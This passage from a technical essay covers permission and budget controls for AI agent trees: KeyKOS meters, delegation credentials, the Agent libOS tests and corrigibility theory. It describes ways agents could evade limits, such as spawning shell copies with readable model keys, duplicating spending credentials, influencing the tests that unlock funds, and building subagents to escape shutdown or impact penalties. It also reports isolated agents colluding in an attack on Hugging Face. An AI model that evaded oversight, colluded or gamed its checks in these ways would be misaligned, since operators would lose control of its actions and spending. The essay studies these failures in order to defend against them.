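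| Make payments | The child can prepare a payment for its parent to send |

Codex and Claude Code remove the spawning tool at the depth limit, but that doesn't stop an agent from starting a second copy of the agent program in a shell. If model access is a separate capability and the shell doesn't have it, the second copy can start but can't call a model. In the running example, B could let its script read files and use processor time without giving it model access.

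Permission to run programs is hard to separate from other permissions, because an ordinary program can use whatever its account can reach. If the model's access key is in a file the account can read, permission to run a shell is in effect permission to call the model. Withholding model access therefore has no effect until the operator removes such keys from the account.

### Why two copies of $10 make $20

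A parent can give two children permission to read the same manual, and one child's reading doesn't reduce what the other can read. Copying this permission is harmless unless the manual is secret, in which case each extra reader might leak it.

A permission to spend $10 is different, because if A and C each have a copy, they can spend $20 between them. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, since each copy is as broad as the original. Narrower copies can also exceed the limit together. For example, four children with $5 each can spend $20. Zhu and Wang point out that two children can have the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last remaining unit.

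There are two ways to fix this. One is to deduct every payment from a single running balance. The children can then hold any number of copies of the permission, because all the copies draw on the same $10. The other is exclusive ownership, in which the parent loses whatever it gives away, as with cash. Khan's Rust library does this within a single program.

Suppose the parent has $10, A wants to make a $7 payment and C then wants to make a $4 payment.

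| Arrangement | A's $7 payment | C's $4 payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a copy with a $10 ceiling | Succeeds | Succeeds | $11 |
| One running balance of $10 | Succeeds | Refused | $7 |
| Each owns $5 exclusively | Refused | Succeeds | $4 |

Only the first arrangement overspends. With a running balance, whoever asks first gets the money, but A and C must both be able to reach the balance. Exclusive shares don't require this access, but here they leave $6 unspent.

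Hardy describes a third arrangement for rights that a program may use only once. When one KeyKOS program calls another, the kernel creates a key for the reply. The receiving program can copy this key, but once anyone uses one copy, all the others stop working. The kernel can enforce this because it controls every key on the machine. CapLease gets a similar result with a ledger that counts how often each approval is used.

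### The Agent Identity Protocol

Agents on different machines don't share a kernel, so recent designs put permissions into signed digital documents, or credentials. These credentials are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that models read and write.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a credential is a chain of signed blocks. The first block names the person or system that granted the authority and lists the permitted tools. It also sets a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of successive delegations, three by default. An agent that delegates work adds a block for the recipient and signs it. The new block can narrow the permissions but not widen them, and it must state the purpose of the delegation. A service that receives the credential checks every signature and every block.

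In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5. It gives a research agent two tools and 50 cents, and the research agent gives a temporary subagent one tool and 10 cents.

These amounts are ceilings on individual credentials. The receiving service checks that the amount isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what agents have spent. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. If that software doesn't track it, the orchestrator could issue 100 credentials of 50 cents each, or $50 in all, and every one would pass the check. The subagent could also make twenty 5-cent calls with its 10-cent credential and spend $1.

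The credential can't solve this alone because it records its ancestors but not its siblings. A service can confirm that 50 cents is less than $5, but to check conservation it would also need the amounts the orchestrator gave its other children, which aren't in the chain.

An agent can add a final block that reports its costs, such as 3 cents and 1,200 tokens. Adding up these reports would give an estimate of total spending. But the block is optional, and by default the agent supplies its own figures, so a gateway's record is a better basis for a limit.

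Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks, 100 in each of six categories, and it rejected all of them. The attacks included attempts to use a tool without permission, alter a credential or delegate too deeply. None used several valid credentials to exceed a total limit, so the test didn't measure whether the protocol controls cumulative spending. An ordinary signed credential stopped four of the six categories but missed the other two because it has no field for delegation depth or purpose.

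The checks add little delay. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.4 milliseconds to a task that took 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one machine.

### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a similar credential with more detailed limits on which tools an agent may use and which arguments it may pass to each one. A holder can derive a narrower credential without contacting the original issuer, within limits on delegation depth and lifetime. An agent must also prove that it has the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

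An argument restriction applies to one call at a time, so a $10 cap on payments allows twenty payments of $10 each. The operator still needs to keep a balance somewhere else to limit the total.

The proposal extends OAuth, a widely used system for giving software access to online accounts. With OAuth's existing method, an agent has to request narrower permissions for a subagent from a central server. Niyikiza objects that every delegation then depends on that server. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that the credential the server issues can carry more rights than an intermediate agent had, because OAuth doesn't require each delegation to be narrower than the last.

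Without a central server, copies of a spending permission can be used to overspend. If A and C present copies of a $10 credential to two shops at the same moment, each shop finds a valid chain and an amount within the ceiling, even if the two purchases together exceed $10. As with disconnected branches of a tree, offline checking is safe only if the parent has divided the $10 beforehand and signed each part over only once.

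Credentials that services check offline are also harder to revoke. Prakash relies mainly on expiry within an hour. A runaway subagent using 10,000 tokens a minute could still use almost 600,000 tokens before its permission ends. *AgentCap* (2026) checks at each use whether any credential in the chain has been revoked, so revoking a parent's credential also cuts off all its descendants.

Niyikiza's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards. The current version dates from June 2026 and expires on 17 December 2026, so details may change.

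### KeyKOS meters and space banks

KeyKOS had permissions with budgets decades before anyone needed them for agents. Tymshare, which sold computing time, began developing it in 1975. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz et al.), one of the three main requirements was more accurate accounting than any system then offered. KeyKOS began running production applications in 1983.

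Every running process needs a key to a meter, which holds an amount of processor time. The kernel has a prime meter that covers all time from now on, and meters can be divided into submeters. Space banks do the same for storage. A department that has bought a megabyte gets a key to a bank with 256 pages of 4 kilobytes each. A bank can also create subbanks for other programs.

A program can copy a key to its meter without adding processor time, because all the copies refer to the same meter. Two processes with keys to a three-second meter share three seconds. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the credential contains the budget, so copying the credential also copies the budget.

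In *Questions about KeyKOS*, Schnabel (2019) asked a mailing list how KeyKOS's accounting worked. Mark Miller, who knew the system from reading and discussion, explained that each unit of time a process used was deducted from its own meter and every meter above it. Linux charges cgroups hierarchically in the same way, but KeyKOS applied this to total processor time, which cgroups can't cap.

A submeter could nominally hold more than its parent. Suppose a parent's meter has ten seconds and its three submeters, A, B and C, have six each. If A uses six seconds and B uses four, the parent's meter is empty, and C can't run even though its own meter still has six seconds.

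When a meter ran out, the kernel suspended the processes drawing on it and called the meter's keeper, a program that could add time and let them continue. Bill Frantz, one of the original developers, added that the kernel always called the keeper of the meter that had run out, which in the example would be the parent's. An agent runtime could do the same by pausing a tree when its budget reaches zero and asking its operator for more.

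Subbanks also draw on their parent's supply. A parent could give a child more storage than the parent was using, but only from storage the parent already had the right to use. Frantz noted that a program could keep a bank solely to make subbanks for others. A root agent that only delegates could manage its quota the same way.

When a program called a service, the program's meter didn't cover that work, because the service ran on its own meter. Linux has the same gap when a process asks a background service to start a program.

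### How Agent libOS combines permission and budget

*Agent libOS*, the runtime mentioned earlier for its hierarchical charging, applies these ideas to agents. It carries out an operation only if four main conditions hold.

| Condition | Example of an operation it would refuse |
|---|---|
| The agent has a capability for this action on this resource | B tries to delete a file that it may only read |
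| The action is within the ceiling for the current task | B may use the network in general, but not for this task |
| A fixed policy or a person approves it | A person declines to publish a change |
| The budget has room for it | B has 3,000 tokens left and the call may use 5,000 |

The agent's process must also be live, and the operation must go through one of the runtime's own functions, where the checks happen. No condition can replace another, so neither a person's approval nor a large balance makes up for a missing capability. By contrast, if a gateway checks only balances, a caller with money left can make any call the gateway supports.

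If an operator writes a task ceiling but leaves out the field for external effects, the runtime adds no restriction on them, whereas an empty list forbids all external effects. If the operator writes no ceiling, the runtime creates a record that limits what the agent can request later, but not the permissions the operator deliberately adds.

The runtime also charges bytes read and written up the chain of ancestors. If it can't determine whether an operation happened, it charges the reserved maximum unless it has a better measurement. The token counts may not match the provider's bill, because one recorded model call can include several attempts to reach the provider. In the paper's main tests with a real model, 189 recorded calls took 195 attempts.

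An agent can also write a new tool while it works. The tool runs in Deno, a program for executing JavaScript and TypeScript, and can reach the runtime only through a single function. Its requests go through the same checks as any other operation, so writing a tool gives the agent no new permissions. If B's script had been such a tool, its requests to the runtime would have counted against B's budget. By contrast, an ordinary script that B had permission to run in a shell could use any access key the host account could read.

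An agent could also try to get around the limits by starting a copy of itself from a state it saved before losing a permission. The runtime compares the saved permissions with the current ones and leaves out any that the operator has since revoked. It also reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's budget, so a tree can't gain tokens by copying its saved members.

### How well Agent libOS worked in tests

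The first evaluation had 33 tasks with scripted actions and no language model. Agent libOS completed all 33 and passed every safety check. It performed all 119 permitted actions and no unauthorized ones.

Three simpler designs each passed the safety checks on only 13 of the same 33 tasks, but they were deliberately basic and the test software simulated some of their effects. Removing parts of Agent libOS gives a fairer idea of what each part contributes. Without attenuation for child processes, one action was unauthorized and one task failed the safety check, so attenuation mattered, but few of the tasks seem to have depended on it.

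The paper's list of areas these tasks covered includes files, child processes, generated tools and saved states, but not budgets. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for the permission checks than for the token or processor limits.

The second evaluation used a real model in 42 runs. Twelve were longer jobs, such as maintaining a code repository or handling a customer's refund in a browser. In the refund job, the agent had to ignore a malicious instruction planted in the customer's text. All 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks.

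The other 30 runs compared showing the agent a short list of tools with showing it the full list, without changing its permissions. Each version reached the right outcome in all 15 of its runs, but only 13 of those were correct in every respect, including the choice of tools and a proper exit. The short list reduced average prompt tokens per run from about 104,000 to 71,000, although the agent made more model calls. This comparison is useful for design, but it didn't test whether the permissions hold. All 42 runs used one model setup, and the paper doesn't present the results as estimates of how often agents in general would succeed.

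Agent libOS runs as an ordinary Python program, not a kernel-grade sandbox. Shells, other native programs and trusted add-on modules can act outside its checks with the host account's permissions. The paper advises running such components in containers or virtual machines when stronger isolation is needed. Malicious text can still mislead the agent into wasting its budget or doing harm within its permissions.

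### Are capabilities too much work?

A common objection to capabilities is that developers must define too many permissions, and may grant everything if a missing one makes an agent fail. The objection has some historical support. *Computer security system* noted that few capability systems worked in practice, fewer had commercial users, and programmers were less familiar with them. Bomberger and colleagues also listed capabilities among the ideas that most Unix developers didn't know. Jonathan Shapiro, who took part in the 2019 discussion, said that too few applications had been built on KeyKOS and its descendants for a sensible comparison with other systems.

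Developers don't always have to deal with capabilities directly, though. KeyKOS could run existing Unix programs on top of its capability system. Prakash's protocol has a simple mode in which the user sets the allowed tools, spending limit, depth and expiry, and the software writes the rules. This removes most of the programming work, but someone still has to choose the values.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, address that choice. A broad permission gives an agent more than it needs, while a narrow one may stop its work or make it ask so often that people approve without reading. They propose a fixed ceiling with a smaller set of active permissions below it. The active set can shrink at any time, but it can grow only when the agent meets conditions set in advance, and never past the ceiling:

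active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means that only permissions in both sets remain. An operator could apply the same idea to money by setting a ceiling of $50, releasing $10 at first and adding $10 each time the agent's code passes a set of tests. If the agent can influence the tests, it may be able to unlock the full $50, so the operator should choose a ceiling that would be an acceptable loss.

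Zhang and Zhang prove that agents can't exceed the ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agents can't change, the monitor correctly bounds each action's effects, and delegation only narrows permissions. The proof doesn't establish that the permitted actions are what the user wanted.

The objection is weaker for spending than for other rights. If a developer carelessly lets every child spend up to $10, a shared balance of $10 still caps their total spending, though one child may use it all. An overly broad right to delete files has no such shared limit, so a child can delete every file it covers. Developers with limited time should therefore write narrow permissions for destructive actions first and rely on the shared balance for tokens and money.

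## Work that the account does not see

A tree-wide account is complete only if every use appears under the member that caused it, on a machine the operator can meter, and before the run ends. Agents that work together must also share a root, and the unit of account must keep its meaning. Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary use.

| Assumption | What escapes when it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
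| The member that asks for work also does it | Work by shared services | Charge the requester's account |
| The operator meters every machine | Work by remote machines and other organisations' agents | A shared identifier and a trusted meter |
| Work ends with the run | Scheduled jobs and follow-up tasks | Limits per task or per person |
| Agents that cooperate have a common root | Groups of separate runs | A joint account for the group |
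| A unit buys the same work every year | Growth in what a fixed budget can do | Regular recalibration |
| Use is a guide to harm | Cheap but serious actions | Separate limits on actions |

### Shared services

Suppose subagents A and B both send queries to the same code-search service on the operator's machine. The service runs in its own cgroup, so the kernel charges the service for the processor time it uses to answer each query. Each agent's account shows only the small amount of processor time the agent used to send its queries.

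The simplest remedy is a flat charge per query. If the service spends 100 seconds of processor time on 100 queries, it charges one second for each. The total is right, but the shares may be wrong. If A's 90 light queries took 20 seconds and B's ten heavy ones took 80, the service charges A for 90 seconds and B for ten, an eighth of what B used.

To charge exactly, the kernel must track which request a service is working on at each moment. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, designed a way to do this for web servers. In an ordinary operating system, a process is both a protection boundary, which keeps one program out of another's memory, and the account that the kernel charges. A web server may handle thousands of clients in one process, so the kernel has one account for thousands of jobs. The kernel also does much of the network processing itself, and it often charged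 that work to whichever process happened to be running, or to none.

A resource container is an account that exists separately from any process. It works like this:

1. When a request arrives, the server creates a container for it.
2. The server binds the thread that will do the work to that container.
3. The kernel charges the thread's processor time to the container, along with the network work it does for that request.
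4. When the thread turns to another client, the server binds it to that client's container.
5. If the request needs a separate program, the server passes the container on to it.

Like cgroups, containers form a tree in which a parent's limits apply to its children. One process can also pass a container to another, so A could send its container with each query and be charged for exactly the work it caused. Ordinary cgroups can't do this for a service that handles everyone's queries in one process.

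### What the container experiments found

Banga and colleagues built a prototype by modifying Digital UNIX, a commercial operating system. Creating a container, binding a thread to it and destroying the container took 5.5 microseconds in total. Serving a small file over a new connection took 338 microseconds, so exact accounting added less than 2% to that time, and the server's throughput hardly changed. Most of the burden was in development, which required about 7,400 new or changed lines of kernel code and small changes in many places in the server programs.

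In the main experiment, some clients requested stored pages while others requested pages that each took a separate program about two seconds of processor time to generate. On the unmodified system, four such programs running at once left the web server with 40% of the processor, and its output of stored pages fell to 44% of the maximum. The researchers then put all the page-generating programs under one parent container with a limit of 30% or 10% of the processor. The kernel enforced both limits almost exactly, and the output of stored pages stayed nearly constant as the number of programs rose from one to five.

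A third version of the system charged network work correctly but set no limits. It did slightly worse than the unmodified system, because the old errors had favoured the web server. Accurate records therefore give no protection unless the system also enforces limits based on them.

Another test flooded the server with bogus connection requests. The unmodified system stopped serving real clients at about 10,000 requests a second. With containers and a filter that assigned the flood to a low-priority account, the server kept about 73% of its throughput at 70,000 requests a second. It lost the rest because the kernel has to receive each message before it can identify the account to charge.

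These experiments limited shares of the processor, not cumulative totals, although a supervisor could read the totals from the containers. The design also relies on services to bind their threads to the right containers, because the kernel can't check this. A process can also detach a container from its parent. Banga and colleagues left out the access rules that a practical version would need, and without them an agent could move its work outside the tree's limit.

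Reumann, Mehra and colleagues addressed the same problem with Virtual Services, which have their own resource budgets and interfere less with one another when they share a database or name service. A service shared by agents may also call a model, in which case it has to use the requester's key at the gateway, or the tokens will count against the service too.

### Other machines and other organisations

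If a subagent starts a job on a second machine, the kernel there opens a new account at zero. An operator who controls both machines can send the run's identifier with the job and add up the two records. Either the total then arrives late, which allows more overshoot, or the operator must set a separate quota for each machine, which may go partly unused.

Agents run by other organisations are harder to include in the account. Suppose B pays a translation company 50 cents per document, and the company's agent starts ten subagents to do the work. If B's operator only wants to control spending, 50 cents is the right figure to record. But an operator who wants to limit how much work agents do unsupervised learns almost nothing from that figure. If the service were free, it wouldn't appear in the money account.

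To count that work, the company would have to accept the run's identifier, meter everything done under it, pass the identifier to its own suppliers and return a usage statement. A digital signature would show who issued the statement, but not whether the figures are right. If the company reports too little, the tree can go over budget, as in Khan's simulation. An independent meter or auditor would help, but either would cost money and reveal how the company works, so few suppliers are likely to agree to one for a small order. The operator can still cap the number and price of outside requests.

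### Work left for a later run

An agent can also leave work behind when its run ends, such as a scheduled job, a ticket for another agent or notes for its own next run. If an agent schedules an hourly check and each run has a budget of 100,000 tokens, the 168 runs in a week can use 16.8 million tokens, even though each run has a correct account and stays within its limit.

The answer depends on whose use the operator adds up.

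| Limit per | What it adds up | When a new allowance begins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One execution tree | With every run | Misses repeated work |
| Task | All runs for one task | With every new task | Someone has to decide what belongs to a task |
| Responsible person | All work done on that person's behalf | At the end of a period, such as a month | One runaway task can stop all of that person's work |

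To enforce a task limit, the scheduler copies the task's identifier to each job it starts. If agents can open tasks, each new task should draw on the account of the task it came from, because otherwise an agent could get a new allowance by opening a task.

A per-person limit is the hardest to avoid by splitting up work, because every run, task and scheduled job counts towards the same total. Apple's daily limit for engineers and Uber's monthly limit both work this way. However, the allowance renews each period, so a job that runs for a year gets twelve monthly allowances. Jobs can also keep running after their owner leaves the company, so the scheduler should stop any job whose owner's account has closed.

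A stricter method requires an agent that schedules a check to set aside tokens for it from its own quota, as it would for a subagent. With 20,000 tokens set aside and 5,000 needed per check, the job can run four times before someone has to approve more. This extends conservation over time, but the reserved tokens sit idle until the job runs. The agent also has to forecast its token use, and in Lin and colleagues' tests models usually underestimated their future use.

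### Separate runs that cooperate

Two runs can divide a job between them even if neither started the other, for example by exchanging messages or editing the same files. They have no common root, so charging each run's use to its ancestors doesn't produce a combined total. A thousand cooperating runs with budgets of 100,000 tokens each can use 100 million tokens in total.

An organisation can put all its runs under one account, which gives them a common root and a limit on their total use. But a limit large enough for everyone's work may not reveal a small group of runs that are cooperating. If the organisation has 5,000 runs a day, 50 cooperating runs are only 1% of them.

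The operator could instead merge the accounts of runs that communicate, but must do so before they exchange anything. If two runs have each used 70,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, merging them under one such budget puts them 40,000 tokens over. The operator also has to define communication narrowly enough that thousands of unrelated runs aren't merged because they read the same public manual. Detecting communication requires recording more of what agents read and write, which takes storage and may expose private data.

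Isolating runs by default is easier to enforce. Two runs can exchange data only after the operator has connected them and given them a joint account. However, agents then repeat work they could have shared, and the isolation may fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

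### A fixed budget buys more work each year

Even a complete account in dollars can lose its meaning over time, because the amount of work a dollar buys changes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The estimate uses price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which track AI models. At those rates, $5 would buy as much work of the same standard in two years as $125 to $500 buys today.

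Part of this fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues restricted the data to open models, adjusted for falling hardware prices, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. An operator who always switches to the best model may therefore get fewer completed tasks for $5, although each task can be harder. Whether $5 buys more or fewer tasks over time depends on whether the operator keeps the standard of work fixed or keeps upgrading.

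The comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier implies a much faster fall than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, to about a fortieth in eight months. It covered prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also depends on how many tokens a model needs. The estimates differ so much that an operator shouldn't reduce budgets by a fixed percentage each year.

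Operators would do better to keep a set of typical tasks, run them whenever models or prices change, and adjust the budget to what they cost. If tasks that used to cost $5 now cost $1, a $1 limit permits about as much work as a $5 limit did before. Each recalibration takes money and staff time, and the chosen tasks may not resemble the next job. Gundlach and colleagues also recommend that evaluators publish what their benchmarks cost to run, which would give operators a second reference for setting budgets.

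### A small bill for serious harm

Even an exact token count is a poor measure of harm. In an earlier example, a call that paid a $10,000 bill used only 200 tokens.

An operator could also give each action a risk score and set a budget for the sum. If sending a message scores 1 and publishing a change scores 20, a budget of 100 permits 100 messages or five published changes. Adding scores helps when many small effects build up, as with unwanted messages. It is less suitable for severe actions, because an agent could use its whole budget on one of them. Severe actions need their own limit, which is often zero unless a person approves.

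People also have to choose the scores, which is difficult because the same command can be trivial or disastrous. Deleting a file, for example, is harmless if a backup exists. A high score will block routine clean-up, while a low one will sometimes permit a serious loss. Checking for a backup before each deletion is more accurate, but it takes time, and each kind of action needs its own rules.

### When a rule binds an agent but not what it builds

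Alignment theory has a more general version of the tree problem. In that version, an agent is an idealized decision-maker that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, or utility, and a subagent can be anything the agent builds. The constraint on the agent is part of its goals, whereas a token limit is in software outside the agent.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent that accepts correction. Their test case was a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should build only subagents that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its normal work as well as possible.

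One proposal, utility indifference, makes the agent indifferent to whether someone presses the button. Let N be the agent's score for normal work and S a score that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent's total score is

N, if nobody presses the button

S + f, if someone does

where the correction f depends on the agent's earlier action. It equals the N that the agent would expect without a press, minus the S it would expect with one. The two cases then have the same expected value, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the button.

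The same correction removes any reason to build subagents that stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery. Suppose a stop function would cost it one point of normal work. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, if someone presses | 10 | −1,000 |
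| Correction f | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction fully compensates for the terrible shutdown score. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown. A variant by Stuart Armstrong avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

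Soares and colleagues object to penalties such as one on subagents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still have a reason to look for something that does the same job without meeting the penalty's definition. A rule to preserve shutdown above all else would not work either, since an agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the wider requirement that an agent reason without creating intelligent subsystems, or else keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. Quotas and sandboxes are attempts to keep subsystems weak or contained.

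### Subagents and impact penalties

An impact penalty is closer to a budget because it counts an agent's effects on the world against it. One kind, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, in order to keep it from gaining too much power.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how building a subagent can defeat an impact measure. In its example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The robot starts eight squares from a red button and pays a penalty if it gets any closer, because it could then press it sooner. If the penalty is high, the robot takes a long detour.

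Alternatively, the robot can stay where it is and build a second robot that takes the short route. The penalty depends on how soon the first robot could get the red button pressed, and it stays at zero because the second robot doesn't take orders. If it did, the first robot could tell it to press the red button, and the penalty would rise. The measure therefore covers only the subagents that the agent controls.

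The penalty still imposes some constraint. If the second robot had to cross the red button to reach the blue one, the penalty would rise as it approached, because the first robot could get the button pressed by waiting. In Armstrong's terms, a rule against having the power to do something weakens to a rule against doing it. Penalties for losing power remain more effective, since an agent that disables itself can't use a subagent that ignores it to hide the loss.

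Other versions of the penalty compare each action with doing nothing on that turn. Once the subagent exists, the first agent can do nothing forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can evade any penalty based on its own future options by restricting those options.

This problem is easier in token accounting, because a fork or a model call is a definite event that software can record and charge to every ancestor, whether or not the ancestor still controls the descendant. In the physical world, it may be unclear what counts as a subagent. Armstrong notes that the second robot could be a brainless machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a rolling boulder.

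### Replies to the subagent problem

Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about its lesson. One compared the question to whether parents are responsible for a vase their son breaks, which depends on his age and much else. This reader expected robust impact measures to need similarly detailed knowledge of the world. Another replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is the wrong concept for impact.

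Several researchers have since proposed agents that accept correction. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent and proves, within a formal model, that the layer counteracts the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, replaces the usual training signal with one that scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected updates. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid environments and in language models that received the modified goal in their prompts.

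In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of the others. Every subagent inherits these scores. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned the scores imperfectly.

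The conditions for that limit are very restrictive. The theorem requires its safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with how much the agent values the future. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if a reward one round later counts for less than a ninth as much as a reward now. If it counts for a tenth, the limit for five rounds is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

times the limit for one round, with the same errors. A long task would need almost perfect learning for the limit to mean anything. Nayebi also says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

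Inheritance fails if an attacker changes a subagent's values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. A spending limit doesn't require this prediction, because the software only has to check whether the next charge fits within the limit.
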